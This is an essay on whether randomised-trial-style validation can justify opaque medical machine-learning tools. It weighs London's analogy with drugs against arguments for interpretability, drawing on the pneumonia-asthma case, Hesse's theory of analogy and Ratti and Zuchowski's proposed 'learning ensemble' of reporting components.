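*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example in this debate, a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their area under the curve was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that weights each feature of a patient and adds up the results.

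Another method in the project produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide admissions might have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

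The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could change the weight by hand.

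Caruana and his co-authors proposed a model that is easier to read than a neural network and more flexible than logistic regression. It gives each patient a score:

score = b + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Here b is a baseline, each f_j is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the predicted risk, and each f_jk does the same for a pair of features. The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so the probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, giving a predicted risk of about 10 per cent. If the model has learned an asthma term of −0.5, the prediction falls to about 6 per cent. A doctor who sees this on a graph can delete the term, which returns the prediction to about 10 per cent, or change it to +0.5, which raises the prediction to about 15 per cent.

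London describes the researchers as preferring less accurate models they could adjust. That is true of their choice in the 1990s, but the readable model of 2015 gave up little accuracy, if any. On data from 14,199 patients it scored 0.857, the best of the five methods Caruana and colleagues compared, while logistic regression scored 0.843. The neural networks had outscored logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the new model recovered most of their advantage.

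London also disputes that the original prediction was biased. The data recorded how often patients died when they received the usual care, and the model predicted this correctly for asthmatics. But the hospitals' decision depended on how often patients would die if doctors sent them home. London proposes working out what kind of judgement a dataset can support, testing the system on that judgement and using it for nothing else. The pneumonia model might have been useful for finding groups of patients who often died despite the usual care and might benefit from more.

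Ratti and Zuchowski adopt this diagnosis. They distinguish a tool's effect function (what it does) from its purpose function (what people want to achieve with it). The model's effect function was to sort patients into high and low risk, and its purpose function was triage, deciding who most needed care. They argue that the developers should have documented that the data reflected aggressive treatment of asthmatics, which would have shown that the model was unfit for triage. In their view, the case gives no reason to prefer a simpler model.

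Caruana would agree with much of this. In the slides for the talk *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) warns that it is always risky to use data for purposes it was not designed for, and that most datasets contain unexpected "landmines" and are much too difficult to understand fully. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can find such problems by studying the data or need a model they can read.

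The history of the case favours Caruana on this point. The researchers found the asthma problem by reading a rule. The 2015 model then showed an apparently lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain too, perhaps for the same reason. The original project had not noticed this. Documentation would have helped only if somebody had already thought to ask about these patients.

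Ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem too. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die under the usual care and 25 per cent would die at home. A model that puts their risk at 5 per cent will do well on held-out records, and also on new patients if the hospital doesn't act on its output. The error would become visible only when doctors began sending these patients home. Reading the model revealed the danger before anyone was exposed to it, as laboratory and animal studies do for some of a drug's dangers.

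London's argument about editing the asthma term is stronger. He points out that every patient's outcome reflects the care that patient received. The edit leaves this distortion in all the other terms, and the new value comes from a doctor's judgement instead of the data. Caruana and colleagues themselves warn against treating their curves as causal, because adding or removing one feature can change the curves for others.

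### How similar the shared features are

The word "associationist" obscures the difference between the evidence from a randomised trial and the associations inside a model. A trial can show that a drug causes an improvement even if nobody can trace the steps in between. A model's associations usually lack this support, and some, like the ruler beside a skin cancer, are plainly not causes. The comparison with drugs works better if the treatment is defined as giving doctors the model's output. Researchers can randomise whether doctors receive the output and test whether it causes better outcomes, whatever associations the model relies on.

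London's closest medical parallel to machine learning is the doctor's own judgement. When a patient differs from those in the trials, a doctor draws on associations from years of practice, which colleagues cannot inspect and might not share. This kind of judgement resembles a neural network more than aspirin does. But few of these judgements have gone through anything like a drug trial, so although they show that medicine tolerates opacity, they do little to show that testing has justified it. London could reply, in line with what he writes about computer systems, that this is a reason to prefer software, whose accuracy is easier to measure and improve.

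Drugs and neural networks can also be opaque for different reasons. Pharmacologists may lack facts about what a drug does in the body, but further experiments can supply them, as eventually happened with aspirin. Developers already have every number in a neural network and still cannot explain in useful terms why it classified a scan as cancerous. Ratti and Zuchowski suggest that this difference may be small in practice, since a molecule can act through millions of entities and activities, too many for anyone to grasp completely. A trial can detect a benefit from either kind of opaque intervention.

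### The dispute over evidence of mechanisms

The claim that testing can justify a treatment nobody understands is controversial in medicine. Ratti and Zuchowski associate it with evidence-based medicine, a movement that asks doctors to rely on the best available research and gives little weight to reasoning about mechanisms. Other scholars, including Veli-Pekka Parkkinen and colleagues in a 2018 book, argue that doctors and regulators should assess evidence of mechanisms alongside trial results.

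Both sides can point to real cases. Mechanisms are easy to propose and hard to verify, and surgeons long accepted the theory behind radical mastectomy. Yet researchers who know something about a mechanism can better choose which patients to enrol, how long to follow them and which side effects to look for. Without that knowledge they have to guess, and the gene therapy trial for Parkinson's disease missed its endpoint perhaps because 12 months was too short.

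Ratti and Zuchowski write that the justification of a trial's results does not depend on theory. This is roughly right for the claim that a treatment helped the people in the trial, which rests mainly on random assignment and sound measurement. It is less convincing for the claim that the treatment will help other people. London's argument relies mostly on the narrower claim. He objects to ranking explanation above testing, but does not deny that theories are useful for deciding what to test.

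### What doctors need to tell patients

Doctors also have to discuss treatments with patients, and Sune Holm (2023) argues in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* that validation alone does not equip them to do so. Holm contrasts the Validation View with the Explanation View. On the first, a clinician is justified in using a system's output if the system has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and devices. On the second, the clinician must also have an explanation of why the system produced that output. Holm cites London among those who support validation by pointing to the black boxes already used in medicine.

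Holm starts from evidence-based medicine, which is supposed to combine research with clinical expertise and the patient's values. In shared decision-making, the doctor and patient discuss the options using the same information. Holm borrows an example in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. It lists the expected side effects but doesn't show why it rated this treatment more likely to succeed than the others. The doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but that is a poor basis for discussing such a serious operation.

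Holm accepts that validation is sometimes enough and claims only that shared decisions require more. But lithium is a problem even for this limited claim. A doctor can discuss lithium with a patient without knowing how it works, by explaining how often it helps, what harm it may do and how it compares with the alternatives. The woman in Holm's example lacks this kind of information. A system that gave her chances of survival under each treatment, with evidence that these estimates were accurate for women like her, would supply most of it and could still be opaque. London's article predates Holm's, but he could make this reply.

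The reply does not cover everything she might reasonably ask. Ranking treatments means weighing a longer life against the burdens of surgery, and she may weigh them differently, so she needs to know what the system counts as a good result. Its developers could tell her this without explaining its inner workings. She may also ask, as one of Swartout's questions did, whether the system considered something unusual in her history, and an average accuracy figure does not answer that.

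Holm adds that no prediction can settle what to do, because the decision also depends on the patient's values. For instance, a patient might reject a treatment that would end an activity she cares about. This is true, but it applies equally to a prediction that everyone understands, so it is not an argument for explanations.

*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses another argument for explanations, the political claim that AI used in high-stakes decisions must be explainable to be legitimate. London addresses a related worry, that opaque systems could let experts impose arbitrary decisions on people. He answers that limiting systems to validated tasks protects people by letting them choose the tool that works best. This seems adequate for someone choosing a diagnostic test, but less so for someone who wants to contest a hospital's refusal to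 admit them.

### Accuracy and benefit to patients

London warns that using less accurate tests can lead to deaths. He writes that, unless there is some compensating benefit, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that a preference for accurate black boxes may also be a lethal prejudice.

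Their main reason is that patients benefit only if doctors respond well to the output. People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, and the authors cite research that found this more likely when the algorithm seems opaque. Suppose that doctors working alone are right in 85 cases out of 100, a black box in 95 and an interpretable model in 92. If doctors follow the black box half the time, regardless of whether it is right, they will be right in 90 cases. If they follow the interpretable model nine times in ten, they will be right in about 91, so the less accurate model gives slightly better results.

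Whether doctors behave like this is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the task. In a study the paper cites, some pathologists wanted software to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to draw their attention to suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves.

London's 2019 article already answers much of this objection by asking for trials that measure clinically meaningful outcomes, since those outcomes would reflect the effects of doctors ignoring or misusing the software. The objection does apply to his remark about lethal prejudice, which moves too quickly from accuracy to benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (London, 2022) gives more weight to structural problems in medicine, which it argues AI will have to overcome. These problems affect the data, the places where hospitals use the systems, and the developers' incentives.

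Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also question whether interpretable models have to be less accurate. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls the trade-off a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. The results of Caruana and colleagues support her view. In addition to their work on the pneumonia data, they predicted hospital readmissions from nearly 4,000 features, and their interpretable model scored 0.7833, against 0.7835 for the best of the less interpretable ones. These were tables of patient data. Images are a harder test, though Rudin and a co-author point to some successes there too. Where an interpretable model is equally accurate, London's argument gives no reason to choose the black box.

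### Explanations added afterwards

Developers can also leave the black box as it is and add a second program that tries to explain its outputs. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, nobody would need the model. In one experiment, explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. In another, people with explanations did worse than people without them.

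*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that these explanations are only approximate, but argues that they can still be useful. People rely on human experts whose stated reasons do not match how they reached a judgement, and science makes good use of simplified models that are literally false. The paper cites a study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also had saliency maps. The maps made them more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Another study found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its input changed.

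This evidence matters because doctors and software will sometimes disagree. If a radiologist thinks a scan is clear and the system reports cancer, their average accuracies do not show who is right about this scan. A map that highlights a label in the corner would give the radiologist a reason to distrust the system. Ratti and Zuchowski recommend such tools to catch shortcuts, but they do not treat a sensible-looking map as evidence that a system works. That caution is justified, because another study cited in the 2025 defence found that explanations can fail to reveal a shortcut nobody already suspects.

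The defence presents post hoc explanations as only a partial solution, and also calls for training clinicians and monitoring systems after they are on the market. Its best evidence comes from comparing people's performance with and without explanations. London could easily accept this. An explanation that improves decisions is worth including in an ensemble, like any other part that has proved useful, but one that merely reassures doctors is not.

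### Patients unlike those in the tests

London's 2019 argument is in tension with his 2015 account with Kimmelman. Kimmelman and London write that deciding whether a trial's results apply to a patient unlike those in it "inevitably draws on theory", and that better theories guide doctors better. In 2019, London emphasised that theories of disease and drug action are often unreliable.

The two positions are compatible as long as somebody can run a test. Researchers can then use theory to choose what to try and a trial to find out whether it works. The positions are harder to reconcile when a doctor has to treat a patient whom no trial covers. The 2015 paper recommends using theory in that case, but the 2019 article gives several examples of untested theories that harmed patients. A partial answer is that some theories are much better supported than others. A doctor who lowers the dose of a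 drug because a patient's kidneys clear it slowly is relying on well-tested knowledge of the body, even if nobody knows how the drug relieves the disease.

Users of an opaque model have less knowledge to help them predict how it will behave in new conditions. In the COVID-19 example, the virus mutates and the typical symptoms change. Ratti and Zuchowski observe that people could foresee the model's decline only if they knew that it relied on those symptoms, or could connect what it had learned with what they knew about the disease. Physiology helps a doctor guess how an unusual patient will respond to a poorly understood drug, but there is no comparable body of knowledge about how a particular neural network will respond to an unusual scan. So even if testing justifies drugs and software equally well within the tested conditions, doctors usually have better grounds for using a drug slightly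 outside those conditions than for using software that way.

London wants developers to find out where a system stops being reliable, and regulators to discourage uses that nobody has validated. This policy is safer than trusting an opaque system everywhere, but stricter than medical practice, where doctors often prescribe cancer drugs off-label. Patients left out of the tests would also have to wait to benefit from the software.

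The policy also requires someone to decide which conditions count as tested. Every new hospital differs from the test sites in many ways, such as the make of its scanners, the age of its patients and the colour of its walls. Most of these differences are harmless, but no trial can check them all, and judging which ones matter takes at least a rough idea of what the model responds to. London could reply that a hospital should first test the software on its own records, which would substitute for the missing theory and cost far less than a new drug trial. That would catch many problems with scanners and patient populations, but it would not have caught the asthma problem, because the hospital's records would also describe patients who had received the usual care.

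## Predictive and generative analogies: what kind of support the comparison gives

London argues from similarities between medicine and machine learning to a recommendation about testing. Whether the similarities support the recommendation depends on what kind of argument this is. Ratti and Zuchowski address this question using the work of Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966).

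Hesse calls the properties that two things share their positive analogy, and the properties on which they differ their negative analogy. In a standard example from 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid listed ways in which other planets resemble the Earth and concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they too had living inhabitants. The table follows the version for Mars in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013).

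| | Earth | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| Known | Has a moon | Has moons |
| Known | Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis |
| Known | Is subject to gravity | Is subject to gravity |
| Inferred | Supports life | May support life |

Horizontal relations, such as the similarity between the Earth's moon and those of Mars, run across the table. Vertical relations, such as any connection between the Earth's having a moon and its supporting life, run down a column. Reid's inference depends on the vertical relations. If moons have nothing to do with life, the moons of Mars are no reason to expect life there, and adding other irrelevant similarities would not help.

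Hesse therefore required that the vertical relations be causal and that the second thing not be known to lack any essential property of the first. The causal condition is probably too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. Pointed metal attracts laboratory electricity, so Franklin suggested that it might attract lightning too. Nobody knew of a causal link between this property and the twelve he listed, but the suggestion was reasonable enough to justify an experiment.

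Reid and Franklin used predictive analogies, which are arguments that if two things share some properties, the second also has a further property of the first. Hesse recognised that analogies can also be used to persuade. People who compare the state to a father and its citizens to children usually want others to accept a moral conclusion about how citizens should behave.

### The comparison as a prediction

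Written as a predictive argument, the comparison between medicine and machine learning has five steps:

1. Clinical translation is associationist, atheoretical and opaque.
2. Medicine nevertheless has processes, such as the randomised trial, that reliably show whether a treatment works.
3. The suitability of these processes depends on the three features in step 1.
4. The construction of machine learning systems has the same three features.
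5. So a similar process will reliably show whether a machine learning system works.

Step 3 is the vertical relation, and the prediction fails without it. In their 2025 draft, Ratti and Zuchowski say that this kind of reasoning has influenced tests of medical AI, citing the breast screening trial as an example. But the trial's researchers would have had the same reason to randomise even if the software had been perfectly transparent.

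Ratti and Zuchowski give two reasons why the comparison is not really predictive. The first is that Reid compared objects, whereas clinical translation and the construction of machine learning systems are processes. The second is that the predicted "property" is an unusual one, a way of testing whether the processes are reliable. London sometimes compares software with drugs and sometimes compares the methods used to test them. Ratti and Zuchowski take London to mean the methods.

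This reason is weak, because people make ordinary predictions about processes too. A brewer who knows that dirty vessels spoil wine can infer that they will spoil beer, since winemaking and brewing both rely on yeast.

The second reason is that the three features do not entail that trials work. Doctors learned from experience that trials can manage the risks that come with the features. Ratti and Zuchowski argue that one can therefore "assume (but not deduce)" that a similar process is likely to work for machine learning, and conclude that the analogy is not predictive.

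That standard would also disqualify Reid's argument, because having a moon and turning on an axis do not entail supporting life. Analogical arguments usually support their conclusions without guaranteeing them, and Hesse required only a causal tendency. So the comparison could still be a predictive analogy, though a weak one.

Under the philosopher Paul Bartha's model of analogy, step 3 has a more serious fault, which Ratti and Zuchowski do not discuss. The model, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets two conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected to the further feature in the first domain, and nothing critical to that connection may be known to be missing from the second.

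Trials work in medicine because researchers can give the same treatment to many similar patients, assign it by chance and measure the results within a reasonable time. Opacity explains why doctors need trials, since they cannot work out the answer from theory, but a trial of a well-understood drug would be just as sound. The three features London emphasises are therefore good reasons to test machine learning systems, but they do not show that the tests used for drugs will work on such systems. To predict that, one would have to check whether software also has the features that make trials work.

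### Analogies that produce a research strategy

Ratti and Zuchowski propose a third purpose for analogies alongside Hesse's two. A generative analogy produces a research strategy rather than a prediction about properties. Researchers notice that a new problem resembles one they have already solved, and they try the same approach. The analogy succeeds if the approach proves fruitful.

On this reading, London uses the comparison to recommend that developers look for the conditions in which a system is reliable, much as clinical researchers do for a drug. The draft adds that the process "cannot be translated one-to-one", so developers may have to change parts of it. Here the result is the learning ensemble, Ratti and Zuchowski's counterpart to the intervention ensemble.

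In a footnote to the draft, Ratti and Zuchowski set aside the persuasive reading because they consider the two fields too technical for it. This seems hasty. Grote's consistency argument, for instance, is about the standards developers ought to meet, and someone could accept it without believing that software works at all like a drug.

### Gamow and the genetic code

Ratti and Zuchowski's main example of a generative analogy is the genetic code. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick published their model of DNA as a double helix with four kinds of base. Proteins are chains of about twenty kinds of amino acid. The physicist George Gamow proposed treating the relation between DNA and proteins as a problem of translating a four-letter alphabet into a twenty-letter one. Searls (2010), in *The Roots of Bioinformatics*, credits Gamow as the first to pose the question in purely formal terms.

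Some of the reasoning was simple arithmetic. If each amino acid corresponded to a pair of bases, there would be only 4 × 4 = 16 possibilities, which is too few. Triplets give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which is more than enough.

Gamow suggested that amino acids fitted into diamond-shaped holes along the double helix, and that the bases around each hole determined which amino acid it would take. There were exactly 20 kinds of hole. But the code was wrong, and by September 1956, according to Nautilus' *The Thrill of Defeat*, the biologist Sydney Brenner had shown that it would prevent certain amino acids from ever being neighbours.

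Crick and his colleagues proposed another scheme in 1957, the comma-less code, in which a chain of bases could be divided into meaningful triplets in only one way. That excluded AAA and the three other triplets that repeat a single base, because nothing in a long run of As marks where one triplet ends and the next begins. The remaining 60 triplets fall into 20 groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, which turn into one another if the reader starts one base later. The code could use only one triplet from each group, so it had room for at most 20 amino acids, which was again the right number, but this code was wrong too.

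*‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered* (Stegmann, 2016) lists more than a dozen codes that scientists proposed between 1953 and 1958. All were false, and nobody proposed the actual code until experimental results began to arrive in the 1960s.

The first of those results came from biochemistry. Scientific American's *The Forgotten Code Cracker* describes how Marshall Nirenberg, at the US National Institutes of Health, planned to add a known RNA sequence to a cell-free system that could make proteins. (RNA is a close relative of DNA that has the base uracil, or U, in place of thymine.) If the system produced chains of a single amino acid, he could infer which amino acid the sequence encoded. In May 1961, his colleague Heinrich Matthaei added RNA that contained only uracil. The system produced chains of phenylalanine, so UUU apparently stood for that amino acid. UUU was one of the four triplets that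 the comma-less code had excluded.

In his Nobel lecture, *On the Genetic Code*, Crick (1963) called Nirenberg and Matthaei's discovery the breakthrough in the coding problem and rejected the comma-less code along with several others.

Ratti and Zuchowski count Gamow's analogy as a success because it gave scientists a new strategy and brought in ideas and computing resources from outside biology. This is fair if success means starting a productive line of research, but the attempt to deduce the genetic code mathematically failed, and biochemists solved it by a different method.

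The best argument for the analogy is that it gave experimenters precise questions, such as how many bases stand for each amino acid and whether neighbouring groups of bases overlap. Crick describes experiments on a virus that infects bacteria, in which his group combined mutations that each seemed to add a base to a gene. One or two extra bases made the gene completely inactive, but three, suitably chosen, left it with some activity. The obvious explanation was that the cell reads bases in threes. Probably no one would have designed this experiment without thinking of the gene as a message.

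It is less clear how much the analogy added to work already under way. Stegmann explains that biochemists had been studying protein synthesis since at least the 1940s, and that some had proposed before 1953 that nucleic acids such as DNA serve as templates for proteins. The historian Lily Kay argued that the word "code" caught on partly because of wartime codebreaking and Gamow's military connections. Stegmann defends the word as a useful description of the proposed mechanisms, but agrees that scientists also used neutral terms such as "scheme".

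### The vortex atom and the organism as a machine

Ratti and Zuchowski's example of a failed analogy is the vortex theory of the atom, which Lord Kelvin championed in the 1860s. Physicists hoped to understand atoms by treating them as vortices in a fluid, like smoke rings. Ratti and Zuchowski suggest that the analogy failed because atoms have an internal structure that methods designed for vortices cannot investigate.

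The explanation is plausible, but it relies on hindsight. Physicists did not discover the electron until 1897, so nobody in the 1860s could have rejected the vortex atom theory on these grounds. The theory also led the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait to start classifying knots, which helped found a branch of mathematics. If a generative analogy succeeds whenever it leads to interesting research, the vortex atom succeeded too, although physicists learned little about atoms from it.

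Nineteenth-century physicists also compared atoms with tuning forks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Atoms emit light at particular frequencies, and the physicists looked for patterns in them like those in musical notes. Quantum theory later explained the frequencies in an entirely different way.

In their draft, Ratti and Zuchowski also discuss the comparison between organisms and machines. They follow the philosopher Daniel Nicholson in distinguishing its use as a theory of what organisms are, as a way of teaching non-experts, and as a guide to research. They treat only the last as a generative analogy. Organisms maintain and reproduce themselves, and their parts depend on one another in a way that a machine's parts do not. But biologists have still learned a great deal by studying one part at a time, as an engineer might study a pump.

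This example supports the generative reading better than Gamow's does. It shows that a strategy can work even if the two things being compared differ in important ways, provided that the differences do not interfere with it. So a critic who objects that software is unlike a drug has to identify a difference that would defeat the proposed tests.

### Does the generative reading avoid prediction?

Ratti and Zuchowski do not consider the objection that their definition relies on a prediction. They say that we can "reasonably expect to be successful" when we apply a strategy that worked on the first problem to the second, because of what the two problems have in common. This has the same form as Reid's argument, with problems in place of planets and "yields to this strategy" in place of "supports life". They also write that there is a "high likelihood" that something like a randomised trial will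 work for machine learning.

Ratti and Zuchowski could best reply by dropping the remark about high likelihood and saying only that methods from clinical translation deserve a try. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a hypothesis plausible can mean either that it has a certain probability or only that there are sufficient initial grounds for investigating it. A generative analogy needs to establish plausibility only in the second sense. With this weaker claim, the analogy would be easier to defend, but it would also give a hospital less reason to rely on those methods before anyone had tested them.

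Even on the weaker claim, the generative reading differs enough from prediction to be useful. A known difference between two things can invalidate a prediction, but researchers can often adapt a strategy to it. Synthetic biologists, for example, borrowed concepts such as noise and feedback from engineering and refined them partly by studying where cells behave differently from engineered systems.

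### The missing record of failures

Ratti and Zuchowski point out that failed generative analogies are rarely recorded, because scientists usually drop an unsuccessful strategy without writing about it. They use this to explain the shortage of examples. It also means that nobody knows how often such analogies succeed, which they do not mention.

If historians know of 20 successes and 2 failures, the success rate appears to be 91 per cent. But if another 180 failures went unrecorded, the true rate is about 10 per cent. Medicine has the same problem when researchers do not publish negative trials.

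Counting only the well-documented cases would not help much either. The philosopher Michael Liston has suggested that physicists may rely on a puzzling kind of mathematical analogy because similar strategies have worked before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that nobody has managed to specify which strategies count as similar. Gamow's code and the breast screening trial both involved borrowing a method from another field, but they have too little else in common for one to be evidence about the other, so the case for the medical model has to come from facts about medicine and machine learning.

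### Reasons to try a method and evidence that it works

In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S shape, which researchers had seen only with morphine. Schaumann conjectured that it might also relieve pain. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did. The analogy with morphine was a good reason to run the tests, but prescribing meperidine on the analogy alone would have been reckless.

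The general point is familiar in philosophy. On a common account, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if learning E makes H more probable:

P(H | E and K) > P(H | K)

Here K is everything already known. People who draw an analogy usually know about the similarities beforehand, so these are already part of K, and pointing them out adds nothing to it. Some philosophers let an analogy influence how probable a hypothesis is before testing begins, but even they do not treat it as a substitute for the tests.

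Whether something is worth trying also depends on the resources it takes. A method with a one in ten chance of working can be well worth trying if few are needed and the possible gain is large, but it would still be wrong to believe that the method works. This difference between reasons to try and reasons to believe matters for AI because the medical strategy is itself a way of producing evidence. The comparison with medicine may justify a hospital in spending money on a trial of its software, and a well-designed trial gives evidence about that software. But neither the trial nor the analogy shows that the medical model as a whole catches more bad tools than another approach would.

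Analogies matter most when better evidence is hard to get. Bartha writes that they can justify a hypothesis when conventional evidence is scarce or unavailable, for example by showing that a new idea is plausible. When London made his comparison in 2019, there had been few trials of AI tools. As trial results accumulate, the analogy should carry less weight.

### Other fields that test what they do not understand

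Opaque systems that work by association also exist outside medicine, although Ratti and Zuchowski do not look at how other fields test them. A dog that detects explosives has all three of London's features. It learned from examples, nobody taught it chemistry, and its handler cannot inspect how it recognises a smell. Trainers test such dogs by hiding samples and counting hits and false alarms. They can also test the dog and handler together, and repeat the test at intervals because either may get worse.

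Aviation is another model. Manufacturers have to use calculations and tests under extreme conditions to show regulators that an aircraft is safe enough to fly. Investigators then study accidents, and their findings can lead to changes in design or training. Engineers understand aircraft much better than doctors understand lithium, so aviation is the weaker match on London's three features. But its methods suit rare and severe failures, which a randomised trial can easily miss.

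Ratti and Zuchowski could accept all of this, because researchers are free to borrow from several fields at once. But the three shared features would then no longer be a reason to prefer medicine, and Ratti and Zuchowski would need another one. They have a good one for medical software, because hospitals want to know whether patients do better with the tool than without it, and randomised trials can test that. This reason is weaker for a program that sorts parcels or screens job applicants, and they intend their account to cover machine learning in general.

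### How to tell whether the analogy has succeeded

A research strategy should be judged by its results, and it is safer to decide beforehand which results would count. Gamow's case suggests a fairly demanding standard. His code was specific enough for Brenner to refute within three years, and the questions behind it led to experiments that answered them.

For machine learning, a successful analogy would have to give developers a procedure they were not already following. That procedure would also have to identify faulty tools or safe conditions of use that existing tests miss, at a cost developers and hospitals can bear. A list of sensible things to document would not be enough, since developers might have written one without the comparison to drugs.

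This could be tested directly. Suppose hospitals are about to introduce 60 AI tools. One group of reviewers reads the usual validation reports, and another also reads documentation prepared on the medical model. Both groups predict which tools will fail in their new setting, and 20 tools fail. If the first group identified 8 of the failures and the second 15, with no more false alarms, the analogy has been useful. If both groups identified the same 8, the extra documentation has added work without improving the predictions.

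The analogy would also have failed if a rival approach, such as accident investigation borrowed from aviation, prevented more harm for the same money. Another bad sign would be if the analogy's defenders treated every disappointing result as a reason to adapt the method further and never as a reason to give it up.

A misleading analogy that everyone had got used to would be the hardest failure to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such analogies can become entrenched because researchers keep producing data that fit them. A hospital that measured only what a drug trial measures might keep finding that its AI tools were safe, and miss faults that drugs do not have. Anyone judging the medical model should therefore also count the failures that turn up in staff complaints, incident reports and software logs, including those the model has no category for.

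## The learning ensemble: a counterpart for machine learning systems

Ratti and Zuchowski propose that developers assemble a body of information around a machine learning system, much as clinical researchers do around a drug. They want this "learning ensemble" to show whether the system works in the setting its developers built it for (ensemble-reliability) and whether it will work elsewhere (use-reliability). They define both terms for drugs before turning to software.

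For drugs, ensemble-reliability means that the search for an ensemble correctly determines whether a molecule is useful and, if so, under what conditions. Use-reliability concerns patients outside the trials. The more closely a new patient matches the diagnosis, age and other conditions in the ensemble, the more reason a doctor has to expect the drug to work.

For a machine learning system, ensemble-reliability is the disposition to give adequate outputs consistently in the original context, and use-reliability is the disposition to do so in a new one. A chest X-ray model may have ensemble-reliability at the hospital that supplied its training data but lack use-reliability at a hospital across town.

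Ensemble-reliability has a slightly different meaning for software, where it describes the system rather than the search. A drug search succeeds if it correctly shows that a molecule is useless, but a developer who convincingly shows that a model does not work has established no reliability of any kind. Kimmelman and London regarded such negative results as one of the main products of clinical translation, and the definition for software does not obviously account for them.

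Formally, a learning ensemble is a set of components c1, c2, …, cn that, within boundaries b of specific conditions sc1, sc2, …, scn, give reasons to believe that a system S is ensemble-reliable. If the same conditions hold within the same boundaries in a new context, there are reasons to believe that S will be reliable there too. For the chest X-ray model, the components might include the model's accuracy in each age group and a record of where the images came from. The conditions might be that the patients are adults and the hospital uses a certain type of scanner.

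### Causes of reliability and evidence for it

In their 2025 draft, Ratti and Zuchowski wrote that a learning ensemble "will lead" a system to function reliably, and that if its conditions hold in a new context, "we can safely infer" that the system will be reliable there too. In the 2026 version, they claim only that there are reasons to believe both.

The draft's definition treats the ensemble as a cause of reliability. This suits drugs fairly well, because giving the right dose on the right schedule helps make a treatment work. Some components of a learning ensemble are also causes. Cleaner training images can produce a better model, and allowing only trained staff to use it can prevent mistakes. But other components are only measurements, such as how often a model misses cancers in women, and measuring that rate doesn't change it.

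The old definition would also have been of little use as a test, because a set of components counted as a learning ensemble only if it led to reliable functioning. A hospital could not have known it had one until it knew the system was reliable. Under the new definition, a hospital can have good reasons to rely on a system and still turn out to be wrong, as with any other evidence. However, Ratti and Zuchowski do not say how strong the reasons must be. They also still write in places as if the ensemble were a cause, for example when they say that more varied data sources increase ensemble-reliability.

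### What a learning ensemble contains

Ratti and Zuchowski group the components into three dimensions. The first, the boundaries of reliability, covers the circumstances in which developers built the system and the reasons for their choices. The performance dimension covers how they measured its outputs, and the functional dimension covers its intended use.

They draw these dimensions from three guidelines that list what medical researchers should report. SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers protocols, the plans researchers write before a trial. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers reports of completed trials, and TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or evaluate prediction models. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI extend SPIRIT and CONSORT, older guidelines for trials of any treatment. New versions of SPIRIT and CONSORT appeared in 2025, as did TRIPOD-LLM, a version of TRIPOD for large language models.

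Under the SPIRIT-AI guidelines, researchers should state the minimum quality of the images a system can accept and the expertise its users need. If the system gives the probability that a skin lesion is cancerous, researchers should also say what a doctor will do with that number, such as removing the lesion if the probability is above 80 per cent.

Each component supports reliability through a positive mechanism, a negative mechanism or both. A positive mechanism gives people reasons to expect adequate outputs. For example, a model trained on images from many hospitals is more likely to have learned stable patterns. A negative mechanism gives them reasons to think that the developers have avoided a known failure, as when a protocol excludes blurred images. Ratti and Zuchowski say that avoiding a known failure makes a system more reliable but is not enough to make it reliable.

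| Dimension | Component | Ensemble-reliability | Use-reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Intended users | – | Negative |
| Boundaries | Hardware and software | Both | Negative |
| Boundaries | Data provenance | Positive | Both |
| Boundaries | Data quality | Negative | Negative |
| Boundaries | Data specification | Negative | – |
| Performance | Performance measures | Both | – |
| Performance | Uncertainty of each output | Positive | Positive |
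| Performance | Explanation tools | Negative | – |
| Performance | Results for subgroups | Both | Both |
| Performance | Reasons for the choice of metric | Negative | – |
| Performance | Reasons for trade-offs between errors | – | Negative |
| Function | Reasons for the purpose | Negative | – |
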